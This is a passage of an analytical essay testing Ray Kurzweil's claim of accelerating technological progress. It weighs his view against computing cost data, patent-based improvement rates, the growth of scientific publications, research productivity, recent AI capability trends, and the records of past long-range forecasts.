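Kurzweil's target is 20,000 trillion calculations per second for $1,000. In 2023 the RTX 4090 fell short by a factor of about 390 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 24 in 8-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit figure for 2025 is still a twelfth of the target, and the rest of the computer costs extra. Two further corrections roughly cancel. Manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, but each calculation for a connection in a neural network needs both, which doubles the shortfall. Kurzweil also used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was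 worth about $1,700 in 2023, which reduces the shortfall by a similar factor.

At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil gave in 2024, a 24-fold shortfall is a delay of six years, and a 390-fold one is a delay of more than eleven. Against trillionfold growth, a six-year delay is a respectable result. But that doubling time doesn't hold for a fixed kind of operation. The 32-bit performance per dollar of these cards rose about threefold in almost eight years, doubling roughly every four and a half years, with no improvement between 2022 and 2025. The low-precision figure did double between the last two cards, almost exactly as expected from halving the number of bits.

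Kurzweil could fairly call cheaper, less precise arithmetic a new paradigm, since neural networks work well with it and he predicted that such calculations would come to dominate. However, this source of growth will soon run out, because 4 bits can be halved only twice. Lower precision also changes the unit, so a curve that runs from 32-bit to 4-bit operations doesn't measure the same function throughout.

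His forecasts for supercomputers came closer. He expected the largest machines to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, in more demanding 64-bit arithmetic. IBM's Blue Gene was supposed to provide 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but its largest machine in November 2006 reached little more than a quarter of that.

Computing per dollar hardly grew before the 1940s, then grew extremely fast, at varying rates, for about sixty years. It has grown more slowly of late, unless one counts increasingly simple operations.

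### Breaks at different dates

If one accelerating curve had governed all of technology, these records should have sped up at around the same time. They did not:

| Record | Best description | Main change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Light per watt | Very slow growth, then fast growth towards a known ceiling | About 1800, upward |
| Small arms | Two rates or a gradual acceleration | About 1830, upward |
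| Accelerator energy | One rate for 60 years, then a lower one | About 1990, downward |
| Computing per dollar | Almost none, then fast growth at varying rates | About 1944, upward |

The Industrial Revolution, with its better metals, chemistry and machine tools, could have driven progress in both light and firearms. More than a century later, computing was still barely improving by comparison. The record for accelerators begins only in 1930, because hardly anyone accelerated particles before then, and growth in particle energy slowed in the years when computing grew fastest. An average of the four would rise at most dates, mainly because a new, fast process joined it from time to time.

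Even that average would overstate the progress of technology as a whole. Ekers draws a simplified conclusion from Price's argument that fields die out if they fail to keep growing exponentially, so the active ones are all still growing. The same selection affects any set of long technology records, because people compile them for functions that improved spectacularly. Few would collect 800 years of data on a tool that improved little, such as the hammer.

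Fast growth in one function can also have little effect on the whole economy. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3 percent in 2000. The share was even smaller before the war. With shares this small, even a doubling of performance every year adds little to overall productivity.

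## Many technologies improving at once

Dozens of technologies can improve exponentially at the same time without being part of one general trend, because engineers in each field may be building on their own earlier work, independently of other fields. A common rate of improvement, or rates that rise and fall together, would be better evidence of a general trend. Looking for either requires a sample that includes products that have improved slowly, such as coat hangers, as well as those that have improved quickly, such as computer chips.

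### Rates for 1,757 technologies

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate how fast nearly every technology in the US patent system improves. Researchers had measured performance over decades for only about 30 carefully defined technologies, which account for less than 15 percent of US patents. Singh and his colleagues used patent data to estimate rates for the rest.

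The researchers began with 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The patent office had classified each one under two systems, one American and one international. Where an American class and an international class shared at least 100 patents, and more than chance would produce, they treated the overlap as one technology. This gave them 1,757 technologies, covering 97 percent of the patents.

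They then used citations. Each patent cites earlier ones, and a patent is central if it lies on many of the citation chains that connect other patents. In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, the average centrality of a technology's patents had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate. The formula fitted to those 30 is, apart from a small correction,

K = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

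where K is the improvement rate per year and X is average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising X by 0.11 doubles the estimated rate.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 4 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Lighting fixtures | 16.6% | 4 years |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
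| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Hair removal and wrinkle devices | 1.9% | 36 years |

The fastest rate of improvement is about 120 times the slowest. The mean is 19 percent a year, but a few very fast technologies raise it, and more than 60 percent of technologies improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. The curve fitted to the distribution has a median of about 12 percent, and the true median is probably a little lower.

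Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster than integrated circuits, for which the researchers use a rate of 36.5 percent. More than half of these 201 belong to computing and communications, where 61 percent of technologies exceed that rate, compared with about 6 percent of all others.

These rates are estimates, and the highest ones are the least secure. The 20 fastest technologies all involve software, and hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods, so their rates come from a formula fitted to other technologies. Because the formula raises e to a power, it always gives a positive rate, even for a technology that has stopped improving or got worse. The method also gives each technology a single rate for the whole period, so it can't detect acceleration or slowing.

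The researchers defend their use of constant rates by citing work on more than 50 technologies in which performance or cost wanders randomly around an exponential. They regard S-curves as short stretches of these noisy exponentials, and say the S-shape disappears over longer periods. If they are right, this supports Kurzweil's claim that single technologies improve exponentially for decades, but not his second level of growth, in which the rates themselves rise.

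The survey's rates also can't be extended far into the past. At 2.8 percent a year, candles would have improved more than a millionfold since 1500, but people could already read by candlelight then, so even the slowest rates in the survey must be recent.

### Which charts people draw

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes charts of computer memory, transistor prices, processor speed, data storage, internet traffic and DNA sequencing. Most of them cover computing and communications, where fast growth is normal. By the patent estimates, about six in ten technologies picked at random from those fields would improve faster than the chip rate, compared with usually one or none in ten picked from all other fields.

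A collection of growth curves can also go out of date. Kurzweil's 2005 book listed a doubling time of three years for processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. By then the growth had almost stopped. Intel's fastest processor ran at 3.0 gigahertz in November 2002 and at 3.8 two years later, as a reader pointed out in a comment on economist John Quiggin's blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). Faster chips ran too hot and leaked too much current. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz, whereas doubling every three years would have brought them to about 600. Chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip instead, so computing per dollar kept improving. This is a fair example of one paradigm replacing another, but the extra processors help only with work that can be divided among them.

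Airliners had their exponential phase earlier. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at roughly 300 kilometres per hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at roughly 900, so speed doubled about every 14 years. At that pace, airliners would now fly at about 27,000 kilometres per hour, but they still fly about as fast as the 707. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Aviation hasn't stagnated, because flying has become much cheaper and safer. Accurate charts of speed and of deaths per passenger-kilometre would therefore look very different.

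Drug discovery became less productive for decades. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, after productivity fell about 80-fold.

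None of these cases refutes the claim that computing grew exponentially. They count against treating computing as a sample of technology in general.

### Whether computing speeds up other fields

Kurzweil replies that information technologies spread into other fields. Once biologists can read genes as data, he argues, medicine becomes an information technology and starts to improve as quickly as the others. The technologies also reinforce one another, since faster computers help engineers design better chips and help biologists read more genomes. On this view, fields that improve slowly have not yet become information technologies.

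In *Singularity draft review* (2005), his longer assessment of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin describes how productivity growth in communications was 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to about 70 percent a year around 1990 for messages that could be sent digitally.

Drug discovery is a harder case for Kurzweil, because it did make the switch. Scannell's group noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s and that chemists could make and test far more compounds. Yet the number of new drugs per dollar kept falling, evidently because other steps held the work up. Clinical trials still take years because patients have to take a drug that long before anyone knows what it does.

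In computer science, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole task when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction f of the task runs s times faster, the whole task runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. If f is 90 percent, the whole task can become at most ten times faster, however large s is. In a comment on Quiggin's blog, a software seller reported that image processing at printing firms had doubled in speed only about once a decade, because memory and disks had not kept up with processors.

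Quiggin also describes a bolder version of the reply, in which slow transport won't matter once people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light. He finds this unconvincing, and it can't be tested against past records.

Even if the reply is right, it describes a new trend. The spread of computers could link many fields from the late twentieth century onwards, so that they begin to speed up together. That would not be evidence about how technologies improved, or failed to improve, before computers.

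### Scientific publications since 1670

Publications are a useful test because they come from many fields and the records go back more than three centuries. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four databases, using the longest for the years 1670 to 2018, and fits curves to the cumulative number of publications by year. A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.1 percent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years.

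They then allowed the rate to change and let the data choose the dates. A lower BIC again means a better fit.

| Curve, all publications | BIC |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 2,206 |
| One exponential | 2,019 |
| Two exponential segments | 67 |
| Three segments | −360 |
| Four segments | −550 |
| Five segments | −550 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first break, and a fifth segment adds almost nothing. The team links the segments to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The exact number of breaks is less certain than it looks in the table, because the analysis treats each year's error as independent. In a running total, each year's figure includes all the earlier ones, so the errors must be related. This tends to make extra breaks look better supported than they are, but the gap between one segment and two is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

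In 2015, Bornmann and Mutz estimated growth rates for such phases by counting the works that later scientists cited. The rate roughly tripled from each phase to the next, from below 1 percent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century to 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and then to 8 to 9 percent until 2010. Like milestone lists, citation data underrepresent older work, which exaggerates the acceleration to some extent. Scientists mostly cite recent work, and an eighteenth-century paper that nobody cites any more is missing from the data.

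Derek de Solla Price expected the growth of science to eventually follow an S-curve, as money and people ran short. Across all publications, an S-curve fits worse than a plain exponential. In the physical and technical sciences, it fits slightly better than the exponential, but curves with several segments fit better than either.

The researchers also compared British publications with the British economy. The publications needed eight segments and the economy seven. The economy grew slightly more slowly, and part of its measured growth is just rising prices, because the series is not adjusted for inflation.

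The segments show that the growth rate of science changed several times, as the society around the scientists changed. A historian who saw only the single exponential might conclude that science has followed one law since Newton. Publication counts measure scientific activity, so a tenfold increase in papers need not mean a tenfold increase in what people know.

### More researchers for the same growth

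In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the going wage.

The growth rate for chips stayed at about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. Research on better corn seed grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields did not grow faster. Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

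The chip figures fit poorly with Kurzweil's second level of growth, in which extra money raises the growth rate, because an 18-fold rise in research only kept the rate steady. A straight line on a semi-log plot can therefore depend on a steep rise in effort that the plot doesn't show, and growth will slow once the effort stops rising.

These results imply values for the feedback exponent p, now defined for a fixed number of researchers. Chip density rose about three-millionfold while research productivity fell 18-fold, so p is about 0.8. US productivity rose a little over threefold while research productivity fell 41-fold, so p is about −2. Both values are below 1, the level at which knowledge would grow exponentially without more researchers. Chip density kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers also grew exponentially.

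Singh and his co-authors cite work that seems to contradict this. Performance in the measured technologies kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents per year did not grow exponentially, and in their own survey the number of patents explains only about 2 percent of the variation in rates of improvement. But patent counts reflect the results of research as well as the effort put into it. If good ideas become harder to find, patents per researcher should fall, so the number of patents can stay steady while the number of researchers grows. The survey also compares different technologies, and pharmaceuticals may well be harder to improve than software at any level of effort. Bloom's group instead follows the same technologies over time.

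Another objection is that Bloom's group measures progress in percentages, so a 2 percent improvement counts the same whatever the starting level. If each researcher instead adds a fixed amount, that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, and research productivity falls by definition. This explains only part of the decline for the US economy, because the economy's productivity rose about threefold while the absolute gain per researcher still fell about 12-fold. For chips, counting absolute gains reverses the result, because the number of transistors each researcher adds has risen enormously.

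Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks productivity normally grows by equal steps. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that it has followed a straight line in the United States and other rich countries since the Second World War, with new ideas adding to old ones rather than multiplying them. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2 percent at first and 1 percent after 50 years. On Philippon's view, productivity is still improving at the same pace when the percentage falls, though economists have often treated such a decline as a slowdown that needs explaining.

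He does find that the steps have become larger over the long run. They grew in the 1930s in the United States, and around 1650 and 1830 in Britain. Long-run growth can also accelerate this way, through a few jumps in step size with linear growth in between.

Over 70 years, a straight line and a gentle exponential stay close together, and the real figures fluctuate around both, so Philippon's result is less certain than the difference between the two formulas suggests. A supporter of Kurzweil could also argue that official statistics miss many improvements, as Nordhaus did about light, whose price fell far more than the official indexes showed. But these omissions would make exponential growth look linear only if statisticians missed a larger share of improvements each decade. That could happen in an economy with more and more free software, but someone would have to show that it has.

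### What people buy when computing gets cheap

In a review, Quiggin asks how much one rapidly improving technology can affect everything else. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. People might then use computers for roughly what they do now, almost for free, in which case computing would become a negligible part of the economy and growth would depend on the slower sectors. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they already had with photography and music, until most of the economy grew at the pace of computing.

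Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1 percent. If that number is ε, spending varies with the price raised to the power 1 − ε. A thousandfold fall in price, with nothing else changing, then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Spending on computing after the fall |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | One thirty-second |
| 0.9 | Half |
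| 1.0 | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | Double |
| 1.5 | 32 times |

Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because the economy keeps growing at its usual rate of about 3 percent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. In 2005 he thought it was slightly above 1. He suggested it might stay near 1 if many problems were like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes many times the previous computing power. He wasn't persuaded that the Singularity was near, but he didn't rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

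Some readers defended Kurzweil against Quiggin. One argued that the elasticity must be well above 1, since computing had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to nearly every car and phone. Another, Tyler Emerson, objected that Quiggin had ignored the book's evidence that computing would keep improving after silicon chips reached their limit. Emerson's objection doesn't answer Quiggin's economic point, because Quiggin had accepted the improvement in computing and asked how it would affect the rest of the economy.

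He republished the review twice, first in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) and then under the title of his original post (November 2026). In the preface to the second repost, he applies the question to AI, asking whether demand will grow fast enough, as the price falls, to pay for the data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others mostly as they are.

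Revenue figures from earlier in the year suggest an elasticity above 1. According to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Better models also attract customers, so lower prices don't explain all of this growth. The acceleration also doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies grew faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

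### One curve or two in AI

AI performance also raises the question of whether progress follows one curve or several. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, dates a speed-up in its own capabilities index to April 2024. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, a steeper one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and a flatter one for the rest. Several accelerating curves came close, and the fourth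 measure showed no speed-up. In November 2026, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent range is 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that the index used covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could show one jump with no change of pace afterwards; the evidence against that reading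 comes from unreleased models.

A faster trend in AI would matter a great deal, but it could not confirm a trend since prehistory, because the series doesn't extend backwards. If task lengths had also doubled every 196 days in the ten years before 2019, they would have grown 400,000-fold in that time. They were a few seconds in 2019, so they would have started at less than a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too short to be a task.

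The speed-up may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* raises this possibility and also notes that the pace may reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies focus on. In Nordhaus's figures, growth in computing sped up after 1985 but was slowing again by the late 1990s.

Kurzweil's long curve doesn't imply that AI in particular should speed up in 2024 rather than 2004 or 2044. If each technology instead follows its own trend, any one of them could speed up at any time. Neither view predicted the AI speedup, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

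## Forecasts drawn from the long trend and their results

People have been making forecasts from a long accelerating trend for more than a century, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. A dated forecast is a stricter test of the trend than a curve fitted afterwards, because nobody can change the forecast to match what happened. Forecasters can still reinterpret what counts as a correct prediction, though, and this considerably affects how accurate their forecasts appear.

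### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of this growth came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage itself doubled only about every 14 years.

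Adams then extended the law, which he had based on sixty years of coal data, into the past to cover a hundred thousand years. He assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and tentatively kept the same rate back to 1400. He thought earlier progress was too slight to measure, but he was sure it had occurred, because "a stone arrowhead is as convincing as a steam-engine."

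His check on the ten-year doubling time was circular, because he calculated the earlier horsepower from the rule instead of taking it from a real ship. He started with an ocean steamer of 1905 with 30,000 horsepower, halved the number every ten years and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he called accurate enough. The *Great Western*, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower, so the real doubling time was closer to 13 years.

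Adams wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, Americans living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have increased power a thousandfold. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that world energy use rose roughly tenfold in the twentieth century, and gains in engine efficiency were far too small to make up the difference. Adams also wrote that bombs would double in force every ten years, which was too slow. That rate gives about a 50-fold increase from 1904 to 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb millions of times as powerful as any in 1904.

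Adams forecast an end date in a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous one's length in years. The Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, which gives the Religious Phase before it 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last about 17.5 years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921." If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. Fisher and Severini, who count Adams among the overlooked forerunners of the Singularity idea, cite only the later date.

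The rule has a worse problem than its dates, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Measured in centuries, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3, the Electric Phase 1.73 and the Ethereal Phase 1.32, so thought reaches its limit around 2205. Measuring in months puts that limit in 1905. The rule also doesn't lead to a limit, since repeated square roots approach 1. In Adams's units, the later phases would go on forever at a little over a year each, and the end comes after the Ethereal Phase only because Adams stopped there.

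Adams may not have meant all this seriously. He left the real calculation to physicists, and in 1904 he had allowed that the mind, like a vegetable, might reach its limits of growth. Burich (1987) argues that historians have misread Adams's mixture of science and history because they missed his love of paradox.

### Seventy-three years of progress since 2000

Kurzweil certainly does mean his rule soberly, and it gives a figure for the present. If the rate of progress has doubled every decade since 2000, then the years from 2000 to 2026 contain

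(10/ln 2)·(2^2.6 − 1) ≈ 73

years of progress at the pace of 2000. That is nearly three times the 25 years he assigns to the whole twentieth century. Progress would now be six times as fast as in 2000.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalls a panel at which a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoengineered entities for a hundred years. Kurzweil thought this a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but replied that the rate was doubling every decade, so a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. That points to about 2026. He seems to have counted each decade at its final rate; if the rate rises smoothly, the same progress takes 30 years. Nobody has built such a machine, unless one counts the bacterium with a synthetic genome that Craig Venter's team made in 2010. But the original hundred years were a guess, so the miss is only weak evidence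 against the doubling rule.

A better test would measure something that both periods produced. The table shows, for six candidates, the gain since 2000 as a multiple of the gain in the twentieth century. Kurzweil's rule requires a multiple of 2.9.

| Measure | 1900 to 2000 | Since 2000 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy | 30 years gained | 2 years gained | 0.07 |
| US income per person | 2.8 doublings | 0.5 doublings | 0.2 |
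| Computing per dollar, in doublings | 36 | 20 | 0.5 |
| US patents granted | 5.4 million | 6.5 million | 1.2 |
| Scientific publications (all up to 2000 = 100) | 98 | 183 | 1.9 |
| Computing per dollar, in calculations gained | 1 | 740,000 | 740,000 |

The life expectancy and patent figures are rounded official figures. The income figures combine Angus Maddison's historical series with official data. The publications row is calculated on the assumption that the total keeps doubling every 17.3 years. The computing row uses Nordhaus's rates up to 2000 and Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time after that.

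The two rows for computing describe the same machines, but progress since 2000 is about half that of the whole twentieth century if we count doublings, and 740,000 times that of the twentieth century if we count calculations. Kurzweil's law does not specify which measure to use. Patents and papers come closest to 2.9, but they measure researchers' output, not what people learn from it.

Perhaps the fairest indicator is Kurzweil's own, the time a paradigm shift takes. If that was five years in 2000, it should now be ten months. ChatGPT fits this forecast, having reportedly reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in late 2022. But the touchscreen smartphone has been most people's main personal device for well over a decade, and no successor is in sight. Examples like these can't settle the question, because nobody has drawn up a list of paradigms that both sides accept.

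A supporter can also argue that invention has sped up but economic growth doesn't reflect it. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) tries to explain why productivity growth is slowing while exciting new technologies, including AI, multiply. It proposes that new combinations of technologies also make production more complex, so whether more innovation raises growth depends on whether its benefits outweigh the added complexity. This may well be true, but anyone who uses it to defend the sixfold pace can no longer use economic growth as evidence, and has to say what other result would count against the claim.

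### Milestones that were due

Modis's 2002 exponential fit predicted shrinking gaps between milestones after the Internet milestone of 1995, starting with 13.4 years. His logistic fit put the next milestone 38 years after 1995, around 2033. In January 2020, Modis reported that none of the milestones that the exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The exponential forecast had done worse than he said, because its next two gaps put two more milestones in 2019.

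In his 2025 paper, Modis counts AI as a milestone of 2023, 28 years after the Internet. His logistic forecast for this gap was ten years too long, and the exponential forecast was nearly 15 years too short. The logistic forecast was closer, but not by enough to settle which curve history follows. Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

It wins only if the milestone after the Internet is AI and its date is 2023. Other choices are easy to defend:

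| Next milestone after the Internet | Gap | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones and social networks, 2008 | 13 years | Exponential fit (13.4) |
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 17 years | Korotayev's hyperbola (17) |
| AI in general use, 2023 | 28 years | Logistic fit (38) |

Modis's rule is to date an event from when society began to feel its impact. That reasonably rules out 2012 for AI, but it doesn't obviously rule out 2008 for social media, which he groups with AI under 2023. If he had listed social media separately under 2008, the first of the three exponential forecasts would have been correct to the year.

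Modis's latest paper describes the method as a heuristic. Neither the next milestone nor its date is settled. In 2020 he thought that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In 2026 he proposed bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing for 2050, so bioengineering and nanotechnology are now expected 17 years later. A panel could make the 2050 forecast testable by agreeing now on a threshold, such as half of the world's adults using a technology every week.

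### Forecasts of a slowdown

Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev published a forecast in 2020 that runs from 40,000 BCE to the early twenty-second century. Korotayev says in a Technology Networks interview, *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, that the acceleration is already over. He places a singularity, meaning a point where hyperbolic growth gives way to slower growth, in 2018. He expects another wave of acceleration in the 2030s, weaker than that of the 1950s and 1960s, with its own turning point in 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years.

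The date comes from dividing history into four production systems. Hunting and gathering lasted 30,000 years, farming and trade 9,400, and commerce and industry 525. The cybernetic system began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years. Each system passes through six phases whose relative lengths stay the same, so the length of the early phases indicates when the later ones will end. But the systems do not shorten by a constant ratio. Farming lasted about a third as long as hunting, and industry an eighteenth as long as farming, while the cybernetic system should last a quarter to a third as long as industry.

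Korotayev also argues that the number of truly important patents has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers who have tried to measure this disagree. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) found that patents increasingly build on existing lines of work and less often displace them. Bryan Kelly and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of US patents since 1840 and counted as breakthroughs those that resemble later patents but not earlier ones. They found a large recent wave of breakthroughs, mostly in computing and genetics.

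Korotayev's remarks on AI now look less accurate. He said in 2020 that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of AI's twelve fields and slower growth in the rest, but progress on several measures of AI has sped up since 2024. This doesn't refute a slowdown across technology as a whole, though it is hard to say what would, because he forecasts slow growth now, faster growth in the 2030s and slow growth again later. He had also interpreted the 2029 end date from the milestone lists as a point after which the pace slows, so he has now given three turning points within ninety years.

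The physicist Jonathan Huebner made a bolder forecast of decline in 2005. He divided the number of major innovations each year by world population, found that the rate had peaked in 1873, and expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. Grinin, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, cites the dispute between Huebner and Modis over this as a notable debate. The result depends largely on dividing by population. Huebner estimated that the rate per person was the same in 2005 as in 1600, but there were about twelve times as many people in 2005, so there were about twelve times as many innovations a year.

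### How Kurzweil's predictions fared

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he scored the 2009 list himself. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted scores from people with less at stake. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers through the online forum LessWrong. The volunteers rated as many statements as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong published the results in 2013. A little over 40 percent of the 531 ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and slightly more were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong thought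 this was a good result for forecasts ten years ahead, which seems right, since many of the statements were quite specific.

In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. More than half of the ratings were plain "false".

The two scores for 2009 differ so much partly because Kurzweil gave credit for near misses, and partly because a prediction with several clauses can look mostly right until someone rates each clause separately. Armstrong's audits have weaknesses too. Forum members are not a random sample of judges, and related statements tend to succeed or fail together, so 105 statements amount to far fewer independent tests. The audits also do not compare Kurzweil with another forecaster who answered the same questions in 1999.

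Whether Kurzweil's wrong forecasts were too early or too late matters more here than how many he got right. He expected people to create most text by speaking to a computer by 2009. By 2019, he expected keyboards to be rare, people to routinely see displays through glasses or contact lenses, and most roads to have automated driving systems. All these forecasts were too early, though some may yet come true. If the overall pace had been doubling every decade and Kurzweil had allowed for it, some of his wrong forecasts should have been too early and others too late. If he had underestimated the acceleration, as he says most forecasters do, the technologies should have arrived earlier than he predicted.

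### What the dates 2029 and 2045 rest on

Two of Kurzweil's best-known forecasts cannot be checked yet. In a June 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, he said he had not changed his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, though AI might need a few more years to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing prize-winning screenplays. He also kept 2045 as the date of the Singularity, and he expects that by then people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI.

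AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at the later date in his 2005 forecast. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. With a trillion dollars a year spent on computing, the world would then add 10^26 calculations per second every year, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all those brains, which he took as the Singularity.

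The numbers in this argument all come from computing, brain research or spending, and none come from the deep history, though that history may well have given Kurzweil confidence that the growth would continue. AI Impacts points out that it is also unclear why the decisive factor should be a billion. If machines equal to all of humanity appear every year in the early 2030s, it is odd to expect no profound disruption until the mid-2040s.

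Kurzweil's 2045 date depended on a faster growth rate than the one he reported in 2024. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, so computing per dollar would have to double about every five or six months to get there between the early 2030s and 2045. At the sixteen-month doubling time he reported in 2024, 30 doublings take 40 years, which moves the threshold to the 2070s. He has kept the date but now describes the event as a millionfold expansion instead of a billionfold surplus. Even a millionfold increase would take 27 years at that rate.

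Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI comes from the same hardware trend plus a forecast about software. He expected engineers to learn how intelligence works by scanning brains, with the resolution of scanners doubling every year. He was mostly wrong about the method, since today's leading AI systems came mainly from training large networks on text and other data. If AI reaches human level by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date and for insisting on the importance of cheap computing when many experts thought the idea absurd.

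### How forecast errors grow

Forecasts from technology trends need an error range as well as a date, and J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how to calculate one in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the average from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm is then

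K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term covers the shocks still to come, which add up over τ years. The second covers the error in the estimated growth rate. A longer record reduces that error, but it counts again in every year of the forecast, so it grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

Suppose that yearly shocks are typically 15 percent. The table shows the factor by which the forecast will typically be off, in either direction.

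| Length of record | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 50 years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 years | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what followed. The actual errors were larger than the formula predicts, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. After they allowed for this, which widens the forecast range by up to about 40 percent over long horizons, the errors matched the theory well.

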